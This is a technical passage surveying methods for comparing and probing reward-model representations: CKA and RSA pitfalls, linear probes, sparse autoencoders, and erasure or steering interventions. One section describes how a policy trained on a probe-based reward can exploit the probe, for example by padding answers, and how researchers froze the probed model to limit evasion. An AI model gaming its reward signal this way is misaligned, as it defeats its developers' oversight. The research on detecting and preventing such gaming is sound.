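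In a linear network, simple algebra shows that the internal features and the outputs can each change without the other. A two-layer linear network computes y = W₂W₁x, and its internal features are W₁x. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged but can stretch or compress the features almost arbitrarily. Conversely, two networks with the same W₁ and different W₂ have identical features and different outputs, like two coffee robots that differ only in their reward heads.

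Braun, Grant and Saxe worked out this case in 2025 and confirmed by simulation that the separation extends to nonlinear networks. They found that neither good generalization nor robustness to noisy inputs forces a network's features to reflect its task. Robustness to noise in the weights does restrict the features, so similarity scores may be more informative for networks trained to withstand such noise.

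*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) made a related comparison in image networks, between CKA and functional similarity measured by stitching. Stitching joins the front part of one network to the back part of another through a trained connecting layer and tests how well the combination works. The two measures could differ significantly.

### A match for the wrong reason

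In the four-action example, the score is high because the model and the people both represent topic. A high score can also arise when two systems represent entirely different properties. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes a ten-category training set in which every photograph had one added pixel whose position indicated the category. A network trained on these photographs relied completely on the pixel, and its accuracy fell to about chance when the pixel was missing.

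The researchers had arranged the ten pixel positions so that they were close together for categories a normal network represents as similar. The RSA score between the two networks was almost as high as between two normal networks on photographs with the pixel, but low on photographs without it. Two networks trained with other arrangements of the pixels also scored much lower. In a similar experiment, a network that relied on a small patch matched recordings from monkeys' visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

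To address the objection that they had rigged the positions, Dujmović and colleagues ran another test in which they placed the pixels using only the ordinary hierarchy of categories. For example, pixels for animate things went near one another, and those for faces nearer still. The resulting network matched human brain recordings as closely as a network trained on normal photographs. Any property that follows the same hierarchy, such as colour or texture, could in principle produce the same match. But the researchers didn't show that such a property explains the published matches between normal networks and brains, and they acknowledge that finding one would be difficult.

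Chatbot answers have hierarchies and correlations too. If the harmful answers in a test set are also the curt ones, a model that represents only tone can reproduce people's judgments about harm. The pixel experiment suggests testing again with polite harmful answers and curt harmless ones.

High scores can also fail to distinguish systems with different functions. *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) compared image networks with three pathways in the human visual system, associated with recognizing objects, guiding actions, and perceiving motion and social interactions. RSA found high alignment with all three. A method that instead compared which images most strongly activate the same component found clear alignment only with the object-recognition pathway.

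CKA is also sensitive to outliers, which matters for small test sets. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey by Klabunde and colleagues, describes a demonstration by Davari and colleagues that moving a single item far enough in one of two identical representations can reduce the CKA between them almost to zero, even though the classes remain just as easy to separate. The fourth power applies here to an item instead of a dimension, so one garbled response with unusual features could determine the score for a whole test set.

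The other weakness inflates scores, because CKA tends to approach 1 when features greatly outnumber items. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias. For two unrelated sets of p random features measured on n items, the usual formula gives roughly p/(p + n), which is 0.98 with 4,096 features and 100 items. Corrected versions of CKA remove the bias, so a study with few items needs to use one.

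### Similar in what respect?

The example assumed that people weight topic three times as heavily as harm, but that ratio isn't fixed. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar means little until one specifies in what respect. He illustrated this with airport luggage. A bystander may group the bags by shape and colour, while a pilot cares about their weight and a passenger about their owner and destination.

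The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1977 that similarity judgments also depend on which other items are in the set. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, the most common answer was Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, the most common answer was Hungary. The political division of Europe at the time was the useful way to group the first set, and geography was the useful way to group the second. Tversky called a feature's usefulness for grouping the items at hand its diagnosticity.

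If the instructions told people to think about what could go wrong, they might place the four actions at (topic, 3 × harm). The two scores would then swap exactly, to −0.41 for the model that drops harm and 0.995 for the one that keeps only harm, even though neither model had changed. Random triplets probably favour the original weighting. When answers are drawn from hundreds of topics, two that share a topic rarely appear in the same triplet, so harm seldom decides which answer is the odd one out.

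Recent evidence suggests that context also affects models trained on such judgments. *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment* (Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues, 2026) describes vision models trained on similarity ratings of medical pathology images and household items, which were collected in deliberately different contexts. The models' performance differed widely between contexts, though the conference abstract doesn't give the size of the differences.

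### Reweighting the features

The most common way to make a similarity score more relevant to a particular purpose is to let each model stretch or mix its features before the comparison. This removes differences in scale that a reward head could correct anyway. For example, a model that represents inputs as (3 × topic, 0.01 × harm) contains all the information the intended reward needs, and multiplying its second feature by 100 raises the score from about 0.995 to exactly 1.

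Reweighting doesn't improve the score of the model that has no harm feature, which stays at 0.995. In theory this reveals the missing distinction, but the difference is only 0.005, and ordinary disagreement between people could easily hide it. Reweighting to match general similarity therefore fixes a feature that is too small, but it doesn't fix a target in which harm has little weight.

The extra flexibility also makes different models harder to tell apart. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine dissimilar image networks all matched a region of the human visual cortex well once the researchers reweighted the networks' features.

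Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured this cost on the THINGS triplets. They took 20 vision models and fitted each one to the human choices with a matrix that could mix all of its features. Several then predicted people's choices nearly as well as the noise ceiling allows, and none was significantly better than all the others. To see whether such a contest can find the right model, they ran it with a known answer:

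1. They picked one fitted model and used it to generate artificial odd-one-out choices, with as much random variation as human choices have.
2. They fitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch, including the one that had produced them.
3. They checked which model best predicted choices about images left out of the fitting.

The comparison should have identified the model that generated the choices every time. It did so less than 20% of the time with thousands of triplets, less than half the time with 100,000, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time. The errors were systematic, since one version of CLIP was often identified as the source of data that another model had generated. Limiting every model to 500 features did not help. Models whose similarity structure had to change most to fit people's choices were the hardest to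 identify. Less flexible fitting identified the right model more reliably but predicted human choices less well.

This matters most to a scientist who wants to know which model works like the human mind. A reward designer can accept several equally good models, provided that each contains the necessary distinctions. But the designer also needs to know how prominent a distinction was before the fitting, and reweighting hides this. A reward head trained on a few hundred comparisons may never find a harm feature that reweighting on millions of similarity judgments could bring out.

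### Asking about one attribute

A more direct approach is to ask people which answer is the odd one out in terms of harm. Their judgments would give the distances 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 for the six pairs. The model that keeps only harm matches these perfectly, and the model that drops it scores −0.5. Dujmović and colleagues recommend a similar use of RSA, in which the experimenter builds the target matrix from an explicit hypothesis. For harm, this requires only a label for each answer and no similarity judgments.

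However, a model that reproduces the original human layout perfectly, at (3 × topic, harm), scores only −0.41 against the harm matrix because topic dominates its distances, even though a linear reward head could easily extract harm from its features. To avoid penalizing such a model, the experimenter has to reweight its features to emphasize harm, which makes the method much like a linear probe.

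*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proposes a score based on this idea. It uses decoders to extract each system's decision variables for a given task, then correlates them between the two systems, so dimensions irrelevant to the task drop out. In the paper's simulation, RSA soon became insensitive to changes in the relevant dimensions because shared variation in the irrelevant ones dominated the RSA score, while the new score continued to track those changes.

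An attribute-specific score can test only attributes that somebody thought to name, whereas general similarity judgments can reveal distinctions that no one anticipated. Each attribute also needs its own data, and much of it may be wasted. If half the answers are harmful, a quarter of random triplets contain three answers with the same harm label, so asking which one differs in harm has no right answer. If only a tenth are harmful, 73% of triplets have this problem. To avoid it, an experimenter would have to select the triplets, which means labelling at least some of the answers for harm beforehand.

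### Restricting the pairs

An experimenter can also keep the general question and compare only answers to the same prompt. This removes topic from the score and matches the comparisons that reward models usually make. One value-learning experiment found that agreement on some of the pairs predicted success better than agreement on the whole matrix, though restricting the pairs isn't guaranteed to help.

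In the four-action example, only the pairs A–B and C–D would remain. People give both the same distance, so there is no variation to correlate. The experimenter therefore needs answers with several degrees of harm. With harm levels 0, 1 and 2 in each topic, the squared distances within a topic are 1, 1 and 4. The model that keeps only harm reproduces these distances, while the model that drops harm gives a distance of zero for every pair.

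Keeping only pairs of answers to the same prompt also discards most of the data. One hundred prompts with four answers each make 79,800 pairs, and only 600 of them (0.75%) share a prompt. The differences within those pairs are small compared with the disagreement between judges, so each pair needs more judgments, as distinctions within categories did in THINGS.

Avitan and Golan suggest getting more information from each judgment by choosing items on which the candidate models disagree. Among the four actions, A, B and C form such a triplet. A model that represents only topic picks C, the car-repair answer, as the odd one out, while a model that represents only harm picks B. But triplets chosen this way are not typical of the answers a chatbot gives, so a score based on them can't be used to estimate agreement on ordinary answers.

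## Can human-named attributes be read out of a language-model reward model?

Probes can read many human-named attributes out of language models, including several moral ones. In reward models, researchers have found features that both people and GPT-4o describe as related to safety. But a probe can reach high accuracy by detecting only a response's length, topic or a few telltale words, so its accuracy means little without baselines for comparison. Even a sound probe doesn't show whether the reward depends on the attribute.

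### Fitting a probe

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a reward model represents honesty. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect responses with honesty labels, or write pairs of responses that differ in honesty and in as little else as possible.
2. Run each response through the reward model and record the features at the final token, separately for every layer. In most language models a token's features depend only on the text up to that point, so only the final token can reflect the whole response.
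3. Fit a linear probe to each layer's features.
4. Choose the best layer on a second set of prompts and report its accuracy on a third.

With labels y of +1 for honest and −1 for dishonest, fitting the probe means finding the direction v and the constant b that minimize

Σ log(1 + e^(−y(v·φ + b))) + λ‖v‖²

where φ is a response's feature vector and the sum runs over the training responses. The first term is the logistic penalty from the Bradley–Terry model. For pairs, the experimenter replaces φ with the difference between the two responses' features and drops b. The probe is then fitted exactly as a reward head is, except that the labels record which response is more honest instead of which one people prefer.

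The second term, called regularization, penalizes large weights. It matters because probes usually have more weights than training examples. With the 4,096 features of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe can fit any labels on up to 4,097 responses if their feature vectors are affinely independent. Perfect accuracy on the training responses therefore doesn't show that the features encode the attribute. The probe has to be tested on responses to new prompts, because a probe trained on one answer to a prompt may recognize the topic in another answer to the same prompt.

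### What to compare the accuracy with

A probe's accuracy should be compared with that of a second probe that gets only surface information, such as the number of words in the response and how often each word occurs. Guessing is rarely the right comparison. If both probes reach 85% when guessing gives 50%, the experiment gives no evidence that the reward model represents anything more abstract than surface information.

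John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check, the control task, in 2019. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For a reward model, an experimenter could give each topic a random label, so that every answer about cooking counts as "honest" and every answer about car repair as "dishonest." If a probe trained on these labels does nearly as well on new answers as one trained on the real labels, the accuracy on honesty may come from memorizing topics.

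Comparing the reward model with its base model, the language model before reward training, shows where the representation of an attribute came from. If honesty is equally decodable in both, reward training probably did not create the representation. If decoding accuracy falls from 90% in the base model to 70% in the reward model, reward training has made honesty harder to decode, which would worry a designer who wanted the reward to depend on honesty.

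Testing the probe on another dataset without refitting it is often the most informative check, because surface clues tend to differ between datasets while honesty should mean roughly the same thing in each.

### A helpfulness probe that mostly measures length

Take 1,000 test responses, half helpful and half unhelpful. Helpful answers tend to be longer, so 80% of them are long, compared with 20% of the unhelpful ones. A probe for helpfulness gives these results:

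| Responses | Number | Probe correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and long | 400 | 390 | 97.5% |
| Helpful and short | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Unhelpful and long | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Unhelpful and short | 400 | 390 | 97.5% |

The probe is right on 820 responses, or 82%, but calling every long response helpful and every short one unhelpful would be right 80% of the time. On a sample with equal numbers of long helpful, long unhelpful, short helpful and short unhelpful responses, length no longer predicts helpfulness, and the probe's accuracy drops to about 59%. On a dataset where 80% of the helpful responses are short and 80% of the unhelpful ones are long, it would be about 36%, which is worse than guessing.

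The reward model may represent helpfulness well, but the probe could fit its labels mostly from length. Lampinen and colleagues' classifiers likewise relied mainly on the easier of two equally predictive properties. Refitting the probe on equal numbers of examples from the four groups would test this. Another option is to subtract from the features whatever length can predict, but this also removes any real helpfulness that comes with length, such as a necessary extra step in a recipe.

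### Six moral attributes

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used probes with matched examples and several controls. The attributes come from psychology's Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral judgment into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The study tested three base models from the research institute Ai2, so it shows what an encoder can contain before reward training, but not what remains afterwards.

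Each attribute had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and 8 for testing. Each pair contained a moral sentence and a neutral one with a similar topic, length and structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the pairs from handwritten examples, and automatic checks removed poor matches. The probes used features averaged over all tokens instead of the final token's features.

All six probes reached 100% accuracy at some layer of the smallest model. The small number of test sentences and the choice of 16 layers weaken this evidence. Reblitz-Richardson notes that even 16 correct answers out of 16 would be compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. Accuracy was at least 87.5% at every layer, including the earliest, where features still reflect mostly individual words, so vocabulary may account for much of the success. Average accuracy was 51% in an early copy of the model with random weights and rose to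 97% within the first 5,000 steps of training. A reward model built on such a trained network would therefore start with these attributes already decodable.

Accuracy was close to its maximum almost everywhere, so the study examined the angles between the probe directions. Two directions have a cosine of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. A reward head that weighted only the care direction would therefore also reward movement along the fairness direction, by about a quarter as much.

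Probes for six non-moral attributes, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment, had an average cosine of only 0.013 when the study built them the same way as the moral probes. The average rose to 0.53 when all six probes shared one set of neutral sentences, so unrelated attributes can look related just because their probes share contrast examples. The moral probes avoided this problem because each had its own matched neutral sentences. They may still share emotional charge rather than morality, since moral sentences are usually more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study did not test this.

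The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The angles did not show these groups. However, there are only ten ways to split six attributes into two groups of three, so the test could not have produced a p-value below 0.10.

Finally, the study fitted probes to moral dilemmas in which two of the attributes conflict, such as a nurse breaking a rule to relieve a patient's pain. On average, about 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane formed by its two attributes, compared with about 4% for planes formed by unrelated ones. The paper interprets the other 88% as a representation of the conflict itself. This interpretation seems too strong, because each dilemma probe was fitted to about 16 pairs in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so much of the remainder could be estimation error.

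### Features first, names afterwards

Instead of starting from a named attribute, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) proposes features first, and people or a language model name them afterwards. It describes a feature vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc gives each direction in the list an activation, and TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec contains the directions, and b is a constant. Training requires no labels and adjusts the matrices and b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Each entry of z is an SAE feature.

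The list can contain more directions than the space has dimensions because only a few are active at once. A plane can hold only two perpendicular directions, but an SAE could use three directions 120 degrees apart. The point (2, 0) has inner products of 2, −1 and −1 with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Keeping only the largest, 2, and multiplying it by its direction reconstructs the point exactly. Researchers hope that a large SAE separates a network's concepts in the same way, so that each feature stands for one concept.

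In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to inspect reward models. They trained the reward models, based on the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2, on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then trained an SAE on activations from three-quarters of the way through each network, first using general web text and then the safety data. The SAE has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time. For the safety data, they used only the last token of each sentence, because safety depends more on a sentence's meaning than on single words.

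To find the SAE features most relevant to safety, they added up each one's activation over all the chosen responses (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), and computed

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all SAE features. C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, an SAE feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only about 0.02. GPT-4o then rated the top-scoring SAE features for relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 32 with the highest rating. Among them are features for the protection of personal data, refusals of illegal requests, and insults.

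This score doesn't correct for length. If the rejected responses contained more sentences, an SAE feature active in every sentence would get a negative score, and only GPT-4o's rating could keep it off the list.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead built the SAE into the reward model, a design they call SARM. They kept the first half of a Llama-3 model, attached the encoder of an SAE trained on web text, and added a linear reward head. The reward is therefore a weighted sum of SAE features, and anyone can look up each feature's weight. In the version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, up to 192 of the 65,536 SAE features contribute to any one reward.

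This version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model nearly twice its size, scored 71.8, and ArmoRM, which learns from ratings of named attributes, scored 66.5. SARM's score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialized layer replaced the trained SAE encoder, so the SAE's benefit doesn't come only from its extra parameters. The replacement made the features both less interpretable and less informative, so this comparison doesn't show whether interpretability itself improved the score.

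Zhang and colleagues froze the SAE encoder during reward training but kept updating the layers before it, so an SAE feature's meaning could change. They named the features once training was complete, which largely avoids the problem.

### Can a language model supply the names and labels?

GPT-4o supplied the names in both studies because tens of thousands of features are too many to read by hand. Shi and colleagues checked its ratings against human ones for 500 randomly chosen SAE features. The two gave the same rating for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can stand in for people in rating how strongly a feature relates to safety.

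The top rating on that question covers both unsafe content and refusals, so it doesn't show the direction of the relationship. The sign of s is supposed to separate the two, but it doesn't always match the feature's description. SAFER's top-ranked feature has a score of +0.59, so it is more active in chosen responses, yet GPT-4o describes it as capturing harmful or discriminatory content. Another feature is in the group associated with unsafe responses, but GPT-4o and a human annotator both describe it as relating to avoiding harm. Both mismatches could occur if these features are active whenever a response discusses harm, whether to encourage it or to warn against it.

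Names can also overstate how well a feature matches a human concept. The researchers behind SARM call one positively weighted SAE feature "ethical considerations." Its example contexts include a warning about requests for sensitive information, but also a stock closing line offering to answer further questions. If the feature partly marks polite endings, its positive weight may have little to do with ethics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAE training doesn't guarantee that features match human concepts.

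Labels from a language model cause a similar difficulty for ordinary probes. Suppose GPT-4o's labels for honesty match people's on 85% of responses, and a probe matches GPT-4o's labels on 95%. The probe could then match people on 80% to 90%, depending on how often people agree with the probe when it differs from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o tends to wrongly label confident answers as honest, a probe that has learned the same error will score well on both the training and the test labels. Human labels for even part of the test set would reveal the error.

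### Do the named features carry the information?

Shi and colleagues tested whether the 32 named features capture something that other features don't. They used the features to rank the training comparisons by how strongly each one supported safe behaviour, then removed the lowest-ranked 4% and trained new reward models. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0% and 94.3%. When GPT-4o-mini chose which comparisons to remove from the smaller model's data, accuracy was 92.6%.

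The effect was much larger when the researchers corrupted some of the comparisons. Corrupting comparisons chosen with the SAE features damaged safety far more than corrupting randomly chosen ones, while accuracy on ordinary chat hardly changed. The features evidently identify the comparisons from which a reward model learns about safety. But this finding concerns the training data, and a feature could identify such comparisons even if the reward head gave it no weight.

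In a small additional experiment, multiplying one safety-related feature's activation by five raised the average reward of 20 chosen safety responses by 1.04 and that of 20 chosen chat responses by only 0.02. The feature can therefore affect the reward. The small effect on chat responses is less informative, because multiplying an inactive feature leaves it at zero.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, ran a comparison that is less favourable to named features. They started from ordinary chat models and publicly available SAEs. They picked the 128 SAE features that were active more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. They then measured how far each response's feature vector extends along each of the 256 corresponding directions and trained a small reward head on these numbers. Its accuracy on two safety datasets and one dataset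 about truthfulness, using the chat model Gemma-2-9B, depended only slightly on the choice of directions:

| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF (safety) | Red-Teaming (safety) | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features of the layer | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Selected SAE directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| SAE activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

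Selecting the directions improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 points over choosing them at random. Information about which response people prefer is apparently spread so widely through the features that almost any few hundred directions capture most of it. High accuracy from a set of SAE directions is therefore weak evidence that those particular directions represent what people care about.

Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions are useful when the text changes. They used the reward heads to filter training data for a policy, and on SafeRLHF that policy preferred the better response 79.9% of the time, compared with 78.7% using all the features and 78.1% without filtering. With 1,000 test examples, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the advantage could be due to chance.

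It is also risky to infer where a network stores something from a small set of features that predicts it. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) found that a probe needed less than 1% of a layer's features to predict whether a language model would solve a problem. The probe predicted the model's own chance of success, not a human-named attribute in a reward model. The paper's pruning shows that a few features are enough for the prediction, but the rest may contain the same information.

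### Using a probe as the reward

If a probe can read an attribute with little compute, a developer may want to train a policy to raise the probe's score. The policy can then learn to exploit any weakness in the probe. For example, a policy trained on the helpfulness probe above could raise the score just by writing longer answers.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this approach on hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims that a language model presents as fact. They fitted probes to the features of the chat model Gemma-3-12B. One probe finds the factual claims in a text, and another estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes grade the retractions and corrections. These probes aren't linear, because they include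 an attention mechanism that weighs a passage's tokens by their context. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger language model with web search.

During training, the reward was the relevant probe's score multiplied by two judgments from the original Gemma model, on whether the text was readable and whether it was on topic. Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model to make them harder for the policy to evade. The policy could then influence the probe's score only through the text it wrote, not by changing its own internal features.

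The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from retractions and corrections, and 35 from inserting these into the text while the policy was still writing, which led to fewer false claims in the rest of its answer. The original model, with no additional training, produced about 31% fewer hallucinations when it used the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections. Training against the probes therefore helped, but much of the improvement came from using them as monitors.

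The researchers looked for signs that the policy had found a shortcut. Without inserted corrections, it made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it had not simply learned to make fewer claims. With 256 candidate corrections for each hallucination, those selected with the probes also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those selected using Gemma's written grades. Linhardt and colleagues found a similar gap between features and written answers in small language models.

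The monitoring caught fewer hallucinations than the validation scores suggested. On validation data, the hallucination probe scored a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen true claim 94% of the time. On text that the trained policy wrote with inserted corrections, 85% of the flagged claims were hallucinations, but the system missed 44% of all hallucinations. Gemini also provided the labels for the final evaluation. The researchers audited some of its judgments by hand, but any consistent mistakes by Gemini would have affected both training and evaluation.

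## Does the reward depend on an attribute that a probe can read?

A reward does not necessarily depend on an attribute that a probe can read. The coffee robot, for example, could represent distance from the laptop perfectly while its reward head gave that distance zero weight. Testing for dependence requires an intervention. The usual ones are to erase the attribute from the features, add more of it, swap internal activations between two responses, or edit the text itself, and each can give a wrong answer.

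### An attribute at right angles to the reward

Suppose the last layer has only two features, honesty and helpfulness, each either +1 or −1, and the reward direction is w = (0, 2).

| Response | Features | Score of the probe (1, 0) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, helpful | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Honest, unhelpful | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 |
| Dishonest, helpful | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 |
| Dishonest, unhelpful | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 |

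The probe identifies every honest response, but the reward does not depend on honesty. In general, moving the features a distance α along a direction v of length one changes the reward by α(w·v) = α‖w‖cos θ, where ‖w‖ is the length of w and θ is the angle between w and v, so the change is zero when θ is 90 degrees.

A probe's score can correlate with the reward even when the reward doesn't depend on the attribute the probe reads. Suppose a reward model gives 2 to helpful responses and −2 to unhelpful ones, regardless of honesty. Half the responses are honest, and 80% of the honest ones are helpful, compared with 20% of the dishonest ones. Honest responses then receive 1.2 on average and dishonest ones −1.2, so the score of a probe that correctly labels each response as honest or dishonest has a correlation of 0.6 with the reward. Making a dishonest response honest, without changing its helpfulness,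 would not change its reward.

Instead of a logistic probe, many researchers use the difference between the average features of positive and negative examples. Here that difference is (2, 1.2), and its cosine with w is 0.51. Adding it to a response raises the reward, but only because it contains some helpfulness. With equal numbers of all four kinds of response, the difference would be (2, 0) and the false effect would disappear.

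The right-angle argument applies only to the features that the head takes as direct input. At an earlier layer, any direction can affect the reward because later layers can convert it into one that does. Many models also rescale the last layer's features before the head. Llama models, for example, divide them by their root mean square. With this rescaling, raising the honesty feature in the first row from 1 to 3 would lower the reward from 2 to 0.89, even though that feature's weight is zero. The effect is usually small in models with thousands of features, because a moderate change along one direction barely alters the root mean square.

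### Erasing the attribute

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed erasing an attribute from a model's features and measuring how much its performance drops. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *Null It Out*:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
2. Delete the part of every feature vector that lies along the classifier's direction.
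3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Elazar and colleagues erased six grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any erasure, 94% of BERT's word predictions were correct.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
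|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% | 13% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries well, but erasing that information did not lower accuracy at predicting words. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for word prediction, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate one. The finding also depends on the setting. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in most of its training, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. BERT's last layer therefore seems to use phrase boundaries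 slightly in that setting.

The first row shows why the control matters. BERT has only 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 of them destroys almost all the information it holds. Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the network and retrained its final part. Accuracy recovered to at least 93% for the other five properties but only to 74% for grammatical roles, so erasing grammatical roles had also removed other useful information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists among the method's assumptions that erasure removes only the target property.

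The four responses show how the assumption fails. INLP first removes the honesty feature. But helpfulness still predicts honesty correctly 80% of the time, so INLP removes helpfulness too. Every response then gets the same reward, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the reward depended on honesty.

Another method removes only the direction between the two groups' averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that this hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. *LEACE* (2023) proved that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average features, and derived the smallest change that makes those averages equal. The method rescales the features so that they have equal variance and no correlation, removes the directions that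 covary with the attribute, and then undoes the rescaling.

In the example, LEACE turns the features (a, b) into (0, b − 0.6a). The honest, helpful response's reward falls from 2 to 0.8, and the dishonest, helpful response's rises from 2 to 3.2. Rewards change even though the head gives honesty no weight, because LEACE also removes the part of helpfulness that honesty predicts. In a balanced sample the two features don't correlate, so LEACE deletes only the honesty feature and every reward stays the same. *MidSteer* (2026) proves more generally that LEACE reduces to subtracting the attribute's direction when the features have mean zero, variance one and no correlations.

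Averages can also mislead after an erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score may still rank one group above another when their average features are equal. In its example, honest and dishonest responses have the same average reward after LEACE, yet a random honest response outscores a random dishonest one 64% of the time. Checking averages isn't enough, since developers use reward models to rank responses.

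Some of the attribute may also survive in a form that linear classifiers miss. Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors until a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. A linear reward head can't turn such traces into a difference in average reward. But if the experimenter erases the attribute at an earlier layer, later layers may recover it, so *LEACE* proposes erasing it at every layer.

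### Adding a direction

The opposite test adds an attribute's direction to the features and records the change in reward. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a single-author preprint that presents a software library, applied this test to two open reward models of about 8 billion parameters. The models are Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has an ordinary reward head, and ArmoRM, which scores responses on 19 objectives and weights the objectives differently for each prompt.

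Nadaf used contrasting examples for six attributes, such as a confident and a less confident answer. The average difference in features, scaled to length one, gave each attribute's direction. He then added between −2 and 2 units of it to the features of a response. These are the results for Skywork, with a column for the ratio of the two measurements:

| Attribute | Cosine with the reward direction | Change in reward per unit added | Ratio |
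|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The reward rose in an almost perfectly straight line, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents the attribute as a linear direction. But by default, the library extracts each direction at the final layer and adds it back there, and the paper names no other layer for this experiment. Apart from the final rescaling, adding any direction just before a linear head, even a random one, gives a straight line whose slope is ‖w‖ times the cosine. The nearly constant ratio of slope to cosine, about 2.9, fits this. The slopes therefore add little information beyond the cosines. Adding the directions at an earlier layer would test the linearity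 claim, because the change would have to pass through the rest of the network.

Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the cosines between the six attribute directions and the reward direction are all far larger than chance would produce. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so we would expect one to raise the reward and the other to lower it, yet both cosines are positive. Perhaps the positive examples for all six attributes share some other quality that the model rewards, such as being fuller answers. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar effect when probes for unrelated attributes shared the same contrast sentences.

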